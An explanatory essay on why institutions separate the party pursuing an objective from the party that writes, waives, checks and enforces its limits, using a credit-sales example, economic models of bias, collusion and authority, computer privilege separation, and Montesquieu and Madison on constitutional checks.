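# Separating the party that pursues an objective from the party that sets its limits

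## What does it mean to separate an objective from its limits?

Many institutions give one party the power to pursue a goal and another the power to decide how far anyone may go in pursuing it, though one person could easily hold both. Judges do not hear cases against themselves. In a well-run accounts department, the person who approves payments does not also reconcile the bank statement. A program on an ordinary computer cannot set how much of the machine's memory it may access. AI developers now build versions of this arrangement, in which one model evaluates or monitors another's work.

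One example is a company that sells building materials on credit. Its sales team earns commission. Builders pay weeks after delivery, and some go bankrupt before paying, so the company's credit office sets a $50,000 cap on each customer's unpaid balance. A clerk in accounts adds up what each customer owes, and the warehouse holds back any order that would push a balance over the cap.

The sales team is the *pursuer*, the person, organisation or AI system that works towards an objective and is judged by how well it does. The cap is a *limit*, a rule that restricts what the pursuer may do, however much it hinders the objective. The credit office is the *limit-setter*, which writes the limit, changes it and grants exceptions to it. The clerk is a *checker*, who checks whether the pursuer keeps within the limit. Some checkers can also stop the pursuer, but in this example the warehouse has that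 power.

The words "whatever this costs the objective" distinguish a limit from a price. If the company dropped the cap and instead docked the team's commission for every bad debt, the team could decide that a risky order was worth the possible loss, a choice the cap does not allow.

### The problem in symbols

Mathematically, the sales team's problem is to choose *x* to make *f*(*x*) as large as possible, subject to *g*(*x*) ≤ *c*, where *x* is the set of orders the team accepts, *f*(*x*) is the value of its sales, *g*(*x*) is the customer's unpaid balance and *c* is the cap. In a textbook optimisation problem, *f*, *g* and *c* are given and the task is to find the best *x*. This report is about who chooses *c*, who measures *g* and who enforces the cap.

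Say a builder already owes $20,000 and wants $60,000 of timber. Under the $50,000 cap, the sales team can sell only $30,000 of it. To book the whole order, the team could raise *c* to $80,000. It could instead record as received a $30,000 payment that the builder has only promised, which brings the measured balance to $50,000. Or it could keep both figures accurate and send the timber anyway, if nobody at the warehouse stops it. The builder ends up owing $80,000 in every case, so an independent credit office achieves little if the sales team keeps the ledger. Whoever defines *g* can also loosen the cap less noticeably, by leaving deliveries that the company has yet to invoice out of the "balance".

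Some constraints are not set by anyone. Quade (1981), in *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, lists nature, circumstance, authority and the decision-maker as sources of constraints. The policy scholar Majone (1974), in *The Role of Constraints in Policy Analysis*, separates constraints that follow from logic or empirical knowledge from those that follow from somebody's decision, which he calls policy constraints. In his pollution example, treating waste only changes its form, because matter does not vanish. Unless waste is recycled or production changes, cleaner water therefore means more waste in the air or on land, and no agency can waive that constraint. A legal ceiling on what a factory may pour into a river is a policy constraint. Both kinds remove options, but Majone argues that it really makes sense to calculate the gain from relaxing a constraint only when it is a policy constraint.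 In the timber example that gain is $30,000 of sales, which the sales team can calculate as easily as anyone.

Majone also notes that if one player picks the objective and another picks the constraints, the second can make the first one's power "largely illusory". A credit office that sets *c* at zero ends credit sales, whatever target the sales director has announced. Majone sees some good in this, because people can take a real part in a decision without making it themselves, as long as the decision-maker has to accept their constraints. But a credit office that answers only for bad debts has little reason to care how many good orders are lost to a tight cap.

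Somebody also has to choose which considerations go into *f* and which go into *g*. Quade describes a New York blood programme whose basic objective was to have blood available whenever and wherever patients needed it, with a possible exception for elective uses. Reducing waste and cost was secondary, to be pursued only as far as availability allowed. Quade calls all of these objectives, but in the terms used here, availability is a limit on the effort to save blood and money, because no saving could justify a shortage.

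### Four jobs that pass for one

"Oversight" covers at least four tasks, though the word is often used as if it meant only one. If the party pursuing the objective also performs any one of these tasks, it may be able to get around the other three.

Writing the limit means fixing the $50,000 and defining the balance. The credit office can do this at leisure, with no particular customer in view. Granting a waiver, which is permission to exceed a limit in a particular case, tends to happen under pressure, with a large order waiting and the customer on the phone. If the sales director can grant waivers, the credit office has written a rule that binds only when the sales director agrees. (After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators wanted NASA to take this power away from the shuttle programme.)

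Checking requires access to the facts. A clerk who sees the bank's records can find out what a customer owes, but one who sees only the sales team's weekly summary learns only what the team reported. Stopping something requires the ability to act before it happens. An auditor who reads the accounts in March can report that the timber went out in November, and the report may well change next year's behaviour, but it comes too late to stop that shipment. The warehouse staff can hold the lorry, but they have no reason to unless someone gives them the figures.

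The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide the work of an organisation in a similar way. They wanted to explain how large companies survive when the managers who make the decisions bear little of the financial result. They split a decision into initiation (proposing it), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring performance and handing out rewards). They hypothesise that organisations of this kind give initiation and implementation to one set of people, and ratification and monitoring to another. The same manager can propose some decisions and ratify others, provided that no one has exclusive control over both sides of the same decision.

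The two lists only partly overlap. Ratification resembles a waiver, since both are a yes or no to a particular proposal. Monitoring is broader than checking, because it covers how well the managers did (*f*) as well as whether they kept within bounds (*g*). The scheme has no separate step for writing a standing rule. Standing rules make limits take little work to run, because the sales team needs nobody's approval below $50,000.

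Fama and Jensen do not think every organisation should split these functions. They argue that when one or a few people hold all the relevant knowledge, it is efficient to let them both manage and control decisions. The protection then comes from making them the owners as well. A shopkeeper who lets a neighbour run up a tab loses her own money if the neighbour never pays, while a salesman on commission who gives a customer credit loses somebody else's. This suggests that who sets the limit will matter most where the damage from exceeding it falls on people other than the party pursuing the objective.

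### From Roman law to a login program

The oldest version of the idea concerns judges. A Roman imperial decree of 376 AD prohibited anyone from deciding his own case or interpreting the law for himself. The *Digest*, a Roman compilation of legal opinion, records the jurist Julian's view that it is unfair for anyone to be judge of his own affairs. The principle survives in the maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, "no one is judge in his own case". In *Iudex in Propria Causa*, the legal historian Yale (1974) finds the same idea implicit in the earliest English legal writers, who assumed that a case needs three different people: a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge.

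In the seventeenth century, the English jurist Edward Coke put into words the principle that no one should judge their own case. He used it to tell the king that the king could not personally judge his own dispute with a subject. In *Bonham's Case* (1610), Coke ruled that the College of Physicians could not judge a case to which it was a party.

The maxim mostly concerns the checker, who decides whether somebody has broken a rule. It is less useful for deciding who should write the rule, a problem that arose in English law. Chief Justice John Holt held in 1701 that it was impossible for the same person to be judge and party. Later in the century, William Blackstone replied in effect that if Parliament plainly enacted something unreasonable, he knew of no power that could control it. A maxim can bind every judge without binding the legislature. Montesquieu and Madison took up the problem of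 limiting such powers.

Accountants have a more mechanical version, *separation of duties*, which requires more than one person to complete a sensitive task. The usual method is to take a function that is essential to the business but open to abuse, divide it into necessary steps, and give the steps to different people. The standard steps are authorising transactions, holding the assets, keeping the records and reconciling the records with the assets. A clerk who both receives customers' cheques and approves write-offs of bad debts could pocket a payment and then write off the debt it should have cleared. If someone else approved the write-offs, the clerk would need an accomplice. Small firms often lack the staff for this and use substitutes such as transaction logs and a supervisor's review.

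Separation of duties overlaps with this subject but is broader. Two people who must both sign every cheque may have the same job and targets. Each can catch the other's fraud or mistakes, but neither has to defend a limit that the other would like to exceed.

Computer scientists took up the two-signature idea in the 1970s. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call it "separation of privilege" and credit Roger Needham with seeing in 1973 that it applied to computers. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples outside computing are bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command.

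The same tutorial contains an almost literal case of *g*(*x*) ≤ *c*. When several programs share a computer, a hardware register holds the range of memory addresses that the running program may use, and the hardware blocks access to any address outside it. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that this protects nothing if the running program can load any values into the register. So the register can be changed only while a particular bit is on, and only a supervisor program runs with that bit on. An ordinary program must not be able to turn on the bit except through an instruction that hands control to the supervisor at the same moment.

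Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate a regress by asking whether a user named O'Hara can get at a file. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara is on the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. In the shared computer the regress ends in the wiring, and in the building-materials company it might end with the board. A sales director who cannot change the cap directly but can replace the head of the credit office can still change it indirectly.

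*Privilege separation* is a somewhat different technique from the two-key lock, despite its name. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH needs broad powers over the machine and must also read data sent by strangers on the internet, so a single programming error could give a stranger those powers. Provos and his colleagues split the program into two processes. The child process has no special powers and handles all the network traffic. For anything that requires privilege, it must send a request to the parent process, which checks the request against a list of what is allowed at that stage of the login and shuts down if the request is not on it. The child can request a signature made with the machine's secret key, for example, but it never receives the key.

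Provos and colleagues report that the split limited the damage from bugs that had let attackers take over earlier versions, including some bugs that nobody knew about when they built it. They also report no noticeable loss of speed. OpenSSH later made the separation mandatory. These results are good evidence for the technique, but the setting was favourable. The list of privileged requests is short and exact, and the parent can test each one mechanically, whereas the credit office has to judge whether a builder will still be solvent in the spring.

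### Second opinions, specialists and rules

A sales manager who asks a colleague whether a customer seems creditworthy gets a second opinion. The manager can ignore that opinion, however good it is, and ship the timber anyway. A refusal from the credit office is different because the manager cannot override it.

Dividing work also differs from separating powers. The company has different people sell timber and drive lorries because the jobs take different skills, and letting a salesman drive would not remove a restraint on anyone. Fama and Jensen treat the benefits of specialisation and the control of managers as two distinct reasons why large organisations survive. A credit office whose bankruptcy experts report to the sales director provides specialised skill but little control over managers.

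The idea most similar to this separation is simply having rules, but the party pursuing the objective may set those rules itself. Majone mentions a manager who, in looking for ways to cut costs, rules out any that would worsen the service to customers. While it lasts, this constraint removes options like any other, but the manager adopted it and can drop it in a bad quarter. A sales team that writes its own credit policy can also change it, however strict the policy is.

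None of this assumes bad faith. The memory register restrains programs, which have no motives, and the two-key lock guards against accidents as well as treachery. Lawyers treat a conflict of interest as a fact about someone's position, so a person can have one without ever acting on it. Suppose a charity trucks food into a famine, under a cap on how many hours its drivers may spend at the wheel. The director takes no commission and wants only that people eat. Whenever the cap binds, fewer people eat, and she feels that more keenly than a salesman feels a lost order. She may judge every case well, but if she alone can waive the cap when the need seems great enough, the drivers' protection depends on how great the need seems to her that day. Her sincerity determines what *f* is, but not who should choose *c*, who counts the drivers' hours or who can keep a truck in the yard.

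## Why not let the party with the mission set its own limits?

A party with a mission may set its own limits too loosely. But an outsider may also set them badly, either from ignorance or because it doesn't care about the work that a tight limit prevents. A numerical example compares both kinds of mistake on the same scale.

### What one more unit is worth

A factory makes a chemical beside a river. If it produces *x* tonnes a day, the owner gains 20*x* − *x*², because each extra tonne brings in less than the one before. The waste harms people downstream by *x*². The owner's gain minus the harm is 20*x* − 2*x*².

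Left alone, the owner expands until another tonne would bring in nothing, which happens at *x* = 10. The owner then gains 100 and the people downstream lose 100, so the total is zero. The total is highest at *x* = 5, where the owner gains 75 and the people downstream lose 25, for a total of 50.

Now someone imposes a limit of 5. The owner's gain is still rising there, at a rate of 20 − 2*x* = 10 per tonne. Economists call this rate the *shadow price* of the limit. It measures the owner's incentive to loosen the limit, per unit of extra output. (Some machine-learning methods calculate a similar number during training.) The owner would pay about 10 for one more tonne a day, whether to lobbyists, to lawyers who could argue that some of the output falls outside the rule, or for a friendlier inspector. The incentive is stronger when the limit is tighter. The shadow price is 4 at a limit of 8 and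 16 at a limit of 2.

The pressure is harder to resist because small concessions look harmless. If the limit moves from 5 to 5.1, the owner gains 0.99 and the people downstream lose 1.01, so the total falls by just 0.02. An owner who can grant waivers could honestly defend that step. But ten such steps raise the limit to 6 and lower the total by 2, and fifty raise it to 10, where the total is zero.

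### Bias against ignorance

Most people with a mission care somewhat about the harm they do. Suppose the owner counts half of it, and so maximises 20*x* − 1.5*x*². The owner then chooses *x* = 6.67, which gives a total of 44.4. That is 5.6 less than the best result, but far more than the selfish owner achieves.

An outside limit-setter has no stake in the factory but knows less about the river. If the outsider aims for the best level, 5, and misses by *e* in either direction, and production ends up at the limit, the total is 50 − 2*e*². The well-meaning owner misses by 1.67, so the outsider does better only if *e* is below 1.67. If the outsider sets the limit at 3, the total is 42, which is lower than if the owner had set it. If the owner counted 90% of the harm, production would be 5.26, and the outsider would have to come within 0.26 of 5 to do better.

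Setting the limit too loose matters less than setting it too tight. Under a limit of 7, the well-meaning owner still stops at 6.67, so the limit has no effect. But a limit of zero, the tightest possible, gives a total of zero, the same as the selfish owner achieves.

The size of *e* depends on who knows what. Fama and Jensen call detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another "specific information", and the people who run a process usually have most of it. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Park and Squintani (2024) study a similar tension, in which a leader has to weigh an adviser's political alignment against competence and diversity of views.

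How much each party knows also depends on how authority is divided, because acquiring knowledge takes effort. In *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011), Stephenson criticises legal scholars for often taking officials' expertise as given when considering who should have authority. He argues that getting officials to use information well often unavoidably conflicts with getting them to gather it. If an outsider will overrule the factory's engineers whatever they find, the engineers have little reason to study the river.

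Limits can also lead an agent to gather more information. *The Economics of Clear Advice* (Szalay, 2005) shows that this can happen when compromise options are removed and the agent can choose only between extremes. For example, a salesman who must ship either the whole order or none of it can't hedge by shipping half, so he has more reason to find out whether the builder is solvent.

### Honest people who misjudge

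The owner who counts half the harm may believe he is counting all of it. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review experiments on such self-serving judgement in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of participants, one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant, read the same file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Each privately guessed what the judge would award, with a cash bonus for accuracy. They then tried to settle, and delay cost both sides money. Despite the bonus, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants'.

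Another experiment varied when people learned their roles. When pairs knew their roles before they read the file, their guesses differed by about $18,600 and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading and guessing, their guesses differed by about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. This suggests that knowing their role changed how people took in the evidence as they read it.

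Warning participants about the bias did not shrink the gap, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut it from about $21,800 to $4,700 and reduced failures to settle from 35% to 4%. This counts somewhat against separation, because a simple exercise that one person can do alone removed most of the disagreement, at least among experimental subjects whose careers did not depend on the case.

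Litigants have a side to argue, but people whose job is to be impartial may also favor the side they work for. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants read identical information about a fictional company for sale. Some were buyers or sellers, and others were auditors working for one side. The experimenters also asked for private valuations and paid participants for being close to an impartial estimate. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) reports that the sellers' auditors gave private valuations 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. If the auditors had only been flattering their clients in public, they should have corrected their figures in private, where they were paid for accuracy.

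Penalties for lying do little to prevent mistakes that people sincerely believe. The better remedy is to keep the checker from having a client. An experiment in Gujarat later tried something close to this with working environmental auditors. The laboratory evidence is good on the direction of the bias but poor on its size outside the laboratory. Real auditors have training and legal liability, which should reduce the bias, but they also collect fees from the same client for years, which should increase it.

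### What the targets leave out

Bias can also come from how an organisation rewards people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who divide their attention between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. The paper's main example is the controversy over paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests did not cover. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

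They prove a sharper result about a building contractor. The homeowner wants attention to detail, which is hard to measure, and prompt completion, which is easy to measure. The contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and does not mind how those hours are divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. If the homeowner adds any bonus for speed, each hour spent on detail loses the contractor money, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. If a fast but careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who does not mind financial risk.

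When the tasks compete only partly, some bonus may be worthwhile. Leaving risk aside, the best rate of pay for the measured task is *B*₁ − *dB*₂, where *B*₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. If an hour of selling is worth $100 but displaces half an hour of credit checks worth $160 an hour, the company loses $80 of checks and should pay the salesman $20 for the hour.

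Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job. In their model, the employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones. This argument for separation does not depend on anyone's motives, and it helps the objective as well as the limit, because the sales team can keep its commission. Splitting the job works only if different people can do the tasks. As they point out, a production worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed, however the jobs are divided.

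A ban can partly substitute for an incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who finds it easier to forbid an activity, such as personal phone calls, than to ration it. The employer should forbid more activities when performance is hard to measure. Whether to forbid an activity depends on how easily people overdo it, so the employer may be right to forbid the more valuable of two activities. The same model also gives an argument against limits, since workers should have more freedom when they bear a larger share of the results themselves.

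Removing bonuses does not remove the problem, because people also work for promotion. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, considers officials on fixed salaries whose careers depend on looking able. In one version, success at either of two tasks shows that an official is able, and success at both adds nothing, so the safest plan is to put all the effort into one. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that agencies with a strong sense of mission neglect whatever lies outside it. In his examples, diplomats take little interest in embassy security, and CIA intelligence officers worry too little about counterintelligence. In an agency whose mission is to launch or build things, the people promoted will tend to be those who launched or built them.

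### Stopping what is already half built

Even a decision-maker who knows everything and fully counts everyone's interests may enforce limits badly. In Tirole's example, a state electricity company starts a nuclear plant and overspends on the first stage. Finishing the plant will cost another 10 and bring benefits of 12, of which 7 is revenue and 5 is value to consumers beyond what they pay. A government that counts both benefits will finish the plant, since 12 is more than 10 and the money already spent can't be recovered. The managers can foresee this, so they have little reason to control costs in the first stage.

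Tirole's solution is to hand the decision to a finance ministry if the company overspends and needs to borrow. The ministry cares only about the budget, so it compares 7 with 10 and stops the plant. Taken alone, that decision wastes 2. But the ministry's narrow goal makes the threat of stopping the plant believable, so managers who want it finished will try harder to avoid an overrun.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Some overruns are just bad luck, and then a useful plant is cancelled needlessly. The arrangement also fails if a prime minister who weighs everything routinely steps in to decide, because that puts the original decision-maker back in charge. A limit has the same weakness if the person who grants waivers is considering the whole mission.

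### Two advocates instead of one investigator

The outsider at the river may be ignorant only because nobody has paid for a proper search. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why hiring two people, each looking for evidence on one side, can be better than hiring one impartial investigator. Tirole's 1993 lecture has an early version of the argument, with the algebra.

The building-materials company must decide whether to raise a builder's credit cap, lower it or leave it alone. Someone can search for evidence in favour of raising it or for evidence in favour of lowering it, and each search takes effort *K* and succeeds with probability *p*. The company follows the evidence if it turns up on one side only, and leaves the cap alone if it turns up on both sides or neither. A contract cannot tie pay to how good the evidence is, so the company pays according to the decision.

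Suppose a single investigator earns a fee whenever the cap changes in either direction, and each search succeeds with probability *p* = 0.6. Searching on one side gives a 60% chance of the fee. If the investigator searches on both sides, the cap changes only when exactly one search succeeds, which has a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, chance. The second search takes more effort and makes payment less likely, because its evidence may cancel the evidence from the first. An investigator who already has good evidence for one side does best to stop there. A bigger fee does not help, because it also raises the amount the investigator could lose by searching again.

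When evidence is harder to find, a single investigator will search both sides, but only for a high fee. At *p* = 0.4, the fee has to be 12.5*K*, so the company pays 6*K* on average for work that costs the investigator 2*K*.

Suppose now that the sales team looks for reasons to raise the cap, the credit office looks for reasons to lower it, and each is paid only if its side wins. With *p* back at 0.6, each side wins when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A fee of *K*/0.24, or about 4.2*K*, makes up for the effort on average. Neither side holds back for fear of cancelling its own evidence, because what it finds can only cancel its opponent's.

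All of this assumes that pay depends on the decision. If the company could pay for each piece of evidence, about 1.7*K* apiece would get one investigator to look for evidence on both sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the reason for the assumption, which is that decisions are easier to verify than information. That is plausible for lawyers and ministers, but less so for an engineer whose tests anyone can rerun.

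Advocates also hide unfavorable findings. A sales team looking for good news about the builder may find bad news, and has no reason to pass it on. Tirole expects opposed advocates to leave things as they are too often, because one side conceals what hurts it while the other has found nothing. A single investigator is likely to err the other way, suppressing one of two conflicting findings to have something to show for the work. Unequal resources are another difficulty. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that opposed parties deliver a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that a state-run investigation may still be better because the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on evidence.

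The order in which the two sides search also affects what the company pays. Beniers and his colleagues let the two sides search over two periods. If the sales team finds good evidence in the first, the credit office can no longer get the cap lowered, only keep it where it is. It will then go on searching only if the company also pays it when the cap stays the same, which means it is sometimes paid for doing nothing. If the sales team searches first and the credit office second, the company can set the credit office's fee after seeing what the sales team found, and it need not overpay. But the decision is then slower or the search less thorough. Many European governments prepare budgets in this order, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

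The advocates model supports having a credit office that argues against the sales team. It gives the credit office no power to refuse an order, because it assumes that a neutral third party weighs the evidence and decides correctly.

### The right to refuse and the knowledge to use it

In Fama and Jensen's scheme, the people who ratify decisions can turn a proposal down. They expect even small charities to have separate ratifiers. One well-informed boss might otherwise run a small charity more efficiently, but the boss does not own it and so does not bear the financial losses from mistakes.

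Fama and Jensen also describe how boards get the knowledge to control managers. They expect a large company's board to include several top managers, who can report on one another, and to protect these managers from reprisals by requiring its consent before anyone dismisses them. Outside directors have reputations to protect. The evidence is that organisations built this way have survived in competition. That is suggestive, but organisations survive for many reasons, and Fama and Jensen acknowledge that one chief executive seems to dominate some of them.

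Requiring approval also blocks good proposals. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, draws on work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to compare a rule that two reviewers must both approve with a rule that either one can. Let *s* be the share of proposals that are good, *W* the value of a good one and *V* the loss from a bad one. Each reviewer passes a bad proposal with probability *a* and rejects a good one with probability *r*. Requiring both approvals is better when

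(1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)*aV* > *s*(1 − *r*)*rW*.

The same condition determines whether adding a second reviewer is worthwhile. Suppose 90% of orders are good and worth $5,000 each, a bad order loses $40,000, and each reviewer passes 20% of bad orders and rejects 10% of good ones. The second review then saves $640 per order in bad debts and costs $405 in lost business. If a bad order loses only $20,000, the saving drops to $320 and the second review is not worthwhile. The formula assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently; if the second makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the second review adds nothing.

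A right to refuse does not guarantee control either. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority* (the right to decide) from *real authority* (effective control over the decision). In their model, a subordinate looks for a project and recommends one, and a superior may or may not have learned enough to judge it. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed one approves the recommendation, because she might choose something worse on her own and expects the subordinate's interests to partly overlap with hers. If the head of the credit office has time to study only one large order in five, the sales team has real authority over the other four.

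Overload and urgency are among the conditions that shift real authority downwards. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they first get involved once it is finished. A limit-setter who first hears of a project the week before launch is in much the same position.

More control also has a drawback in their model. If *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *b* is what the subordinate gains from having a favourite project approved, the subordinate's expected reward for finding such a project is (1 − *E*)*b*. Raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts that reward by three quarters, so the subordinate searches less. Giving the subordinate formal authority encourages initiative, but the superior loses control over the choice. When the superior's and subordinate's goals differ sharply, the superior's formal authority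 can also reduce communication, because the subordinate worries about how a well-informed superior will use the information. People may therefore share the least information with a limit-setter chosen for complete indifference to the mission.

The argument that uninformed superiors approve whatever reaches them holds only when approving is a better guess than refusing. A credit office that refuses every large order unless the sales team proves the builder solvent keeps real authority even when it knows little, though it also turns away some good orders.

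### When the checker can sell its silence

A checker with full information may still keep quiet. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Tirole modelled an organisation with a principal at the top, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who checks the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent would rather hide. The supervisor can suppress the proof but cannot forge it, so the agent may offer something in return for silence, such as money, favours or a future job.

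In the factory example, the owner gains 75 under a limit of 5 and 100 without it, so the inspector's silence is worth up to 25 to the owner. If secret payments cost nothing to arrange, the principal has to offer the inspector at least 25 for reporting a violation. If half the value of a bribe is lost in hiding it, 12.5 is enough. Obstacles to private deals are therefore useful even when they don't stop every deal, because they reduce the reward the principal has to offer.

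The principal can also reduce the value of the inspector's silence. Setting the limit at 6 instead of 5 lowers that value from 25 to 16, while the total falls only from 50 to 48. A slightly worse limit may therefore be the better choice when the inspector is corruptible. Tirole's 1993 lecture makes a similar case for rigid bureaucratic rules, which waste what officials know but leave them fewer favours to sell. One example is a government auction that puts price ahead of quality, since a procurement officer can hide a favour to a friend in a judgement about quality.

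In this model, an interest group captures an agency by getting it to suppress information, so a group has the most influence when it gains from the agency's silence. Groups other than industry can gain this way. Tirole imagines an agency with evidence that a polluting project would be profitable enough to approve. Environmentalists would gain if the agency withheld that evidence. If the project would instead reduce pollution and the agency learned that it was cheap, they would want the evidence published and would have no reason to pay for silence.

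Laffont explains that dividing the checking between two regulators can make such deals harder, because each regulator who refuses a deal also makes it harder for the other to strike one. These arguments assume that the regulators do not collude with each other, which he calls a major weakness. If they collude perfectly, they amount to a single regulator. He also warns against having officials supervise one another, since two people who can report each other can easily agree not to. In work with Mathieu Meleu on poorer countries, Laffont found that most of the conditions there, such as costly public funds and large gaps in information, make separate regulators more valuable but also make it more expensive to keep them from colluding.

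## How do constitutions keep power from setting its own limits?

A credit office can appeal to the company's board, and an inspector can appeal to the ministry that employs him, but the people who run a country have nobody above them. They write the limits on their own power, decide whether they have kept to those limits, and command the police who would enforce them. A constitution therefore has to give some of these people the power to check others.

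In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French magistrate Montesquieu gave the best-known account of how a constitution can keep those in power from setting their own limits. Book XI, chapter 6, ostensibly about England, divides government into making laws, executing them (for Montesquieu, mainly war, diplomacy and public security) and judging crimes and disputes. He defines political liberty as the peace of mind people have when they believe they are safe, and asks which combinations of powers would destroy it. If the same people make and execute the laws, they can write tyrannical laws and execute them tyrannically. A judge who can also legislate has arbitrary power over life and liberty, since he can make up the law for the case in front of him. A judge who also holds executive power has the strength of an oppressor.

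Montesquieu wanted the branches to check one another. He distinguishes the power to enact from the power to block, and lets the executive block laws but not write them. The legislature cannot stop the executive while it is acting, but it can later examine how the executive carried out the laws, and it grants money and troops for only a year at a time. A credit office that can refuse an order but cannot sell timber itself has a similar power to block. It can enforce the cap without taking over the sales team's work. Montesquieu's account of England was idealised, though. Ministers there sat in Parliament and needed its support, so the people making the laws and the people executing them already overlapped.

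### Why written boundaries do not hold

Forty years later, James Madison defended the proposed American constitution against the charge that it mixed the branches together. In No. 47 of *The Federalist*, a series of essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay, he agrees that it is tyranny for the same people to hold all powers, even if they were elected. But he reads Montesquieu as objecting only when the same people hold the whole of two powers. A president who can veto bills has a small share in lawmaking, which Madison thinks is harmless and, as he goes on to argue, necessary.

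Several state constitutions already required the branches to stay separate, but Federalist No. 48 describes how badly these "parchment barriers" had worked. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia, had complained that the state's legislature often settled disputes that belonged in court and was growing used to directing the executive. Judges and executive officers were in no position to resist because they depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs.

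Pennsylvania had tried using a separate body, the Council of Censors, to check for violations of the state constitution. The council met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had violated the constitution repeatedly, for example by interfering with jury trials and judges' salaries. Madison says in Federalist No. 50 that he knew of no legislative practice that changed as a result. Some of the most active censors had themselves led the legislature or the executive during the years under review, and the censors split into the same two groups on almost every question.

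Madison argues in Federalist No. 51 that written boundaries are not enough. The people in each branch also need the "constitutional means" and the "personal motives" to resist the others. The means include the president's veto and judges' permanent tenure. The motive comes from ambition, since someone who wants to be a powerful senator has a reason to defend the Senate's powers, whatever he thinks of the constitution. A company that sells on credit needs both too. A clerk who hates bad debts can't prevent them without the power to stop a delivery, and a head of credit who can refuse any order lacks the motive to do so if he hopes for a promotion into sales.

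Madison also wanted the defences to match the danger. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he approved of splitting it into two chambers. He generally wanted the branches to have little say in choosing one another's members. He made an exception for judges, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, because he expected permanent tenure to quickly end any sense of dependence on those who appointed them.

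### Judging one's own case anyway

Madison's scheme still leaves each branch to judge itself on some matters. Members of Congress vote on their own pay, and each chamber decides disputes over its members' elections. Supreme Court justices each decide alone whether they are too biased to hear a case. When federal judges sue over judicial salaries, every judge who could hear the suit may have money at stake. The Supreme Court lets judges hear these suits anyway, reasoning that the disqualification rule doesn't apply when it would disqualify every judge.

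The law professor Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, argues that letting an institution set its own limits is often the better choice. Sometimes no impartial judge exists. If federal courts could not decide the limits of their own jurisdiction, state courts would decide the limits of theirs. Similarly, a court that stops the legislature from judging the limits of legislative power ends up judging the limits of its own.

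In other cases an impartial outsider exists but costs too much. Local tennis tournaments, for example, have players call their own lines in the early rounds rather than pay for a referee at every match. Outsiders may also know less or act too slowly. Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though they might be the president's own accomplices. He argued that a well-timed pardon can end a rebellion and that a legislature takes too long to convene.

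The debate over congressional pay at the Philadelphia convention of 1787 shows a drawback of separation that was missing from the example of the factory by the river. Madison thought it indecent for legislators to set their own pay. The alternative was to have the states pay them, but Hamilton objected that "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Whoever sets a legislator's salary can use it to influence how he votes on everything else. Madison suggested tying pay to the price of wheat or some other commodity, so that nobody would have discretion over it. Most delegates thought a fixed standard unworkable or likely to turn people against the constitution, so they let Congress decide. Roger Sherman worried that members would set their pay too low.

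Defenders of the maxim can narrow it to a rule that nobody may judge a case in which he is a party or stands to gain money directly. Designers could then treat any other conflict of interest as one concern to weigh among several. Vermeule answers that the narrower rule does not fit the law. It would not cover *Bonham's Case*, where the College of Physicians kept part of the fines but presumably did not pass them on to the members who imposed them. It would also bar judges from hearing suits over judicial salaries, which courts allow them to do.

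This objection is strong against the narrow maxim as a description of American law, but weaker against it as advice. Some of the arrangements Vermeule defends come with safeguards. A congressional pay rise cannot take effect until after an election, and a chamber needs a two-thirds vote to expel a member. Vermeule treats such rules as marginal, but they look like precautions against a known hazard. He also doubts that politicians will leave independent bodies alone. In Arizona, for example, the governor and state senate removed the chair of an independent districting commission in 2011. The commission kept its independence because the state's supreme court, which the governor did not control, reinstated her within weeks.

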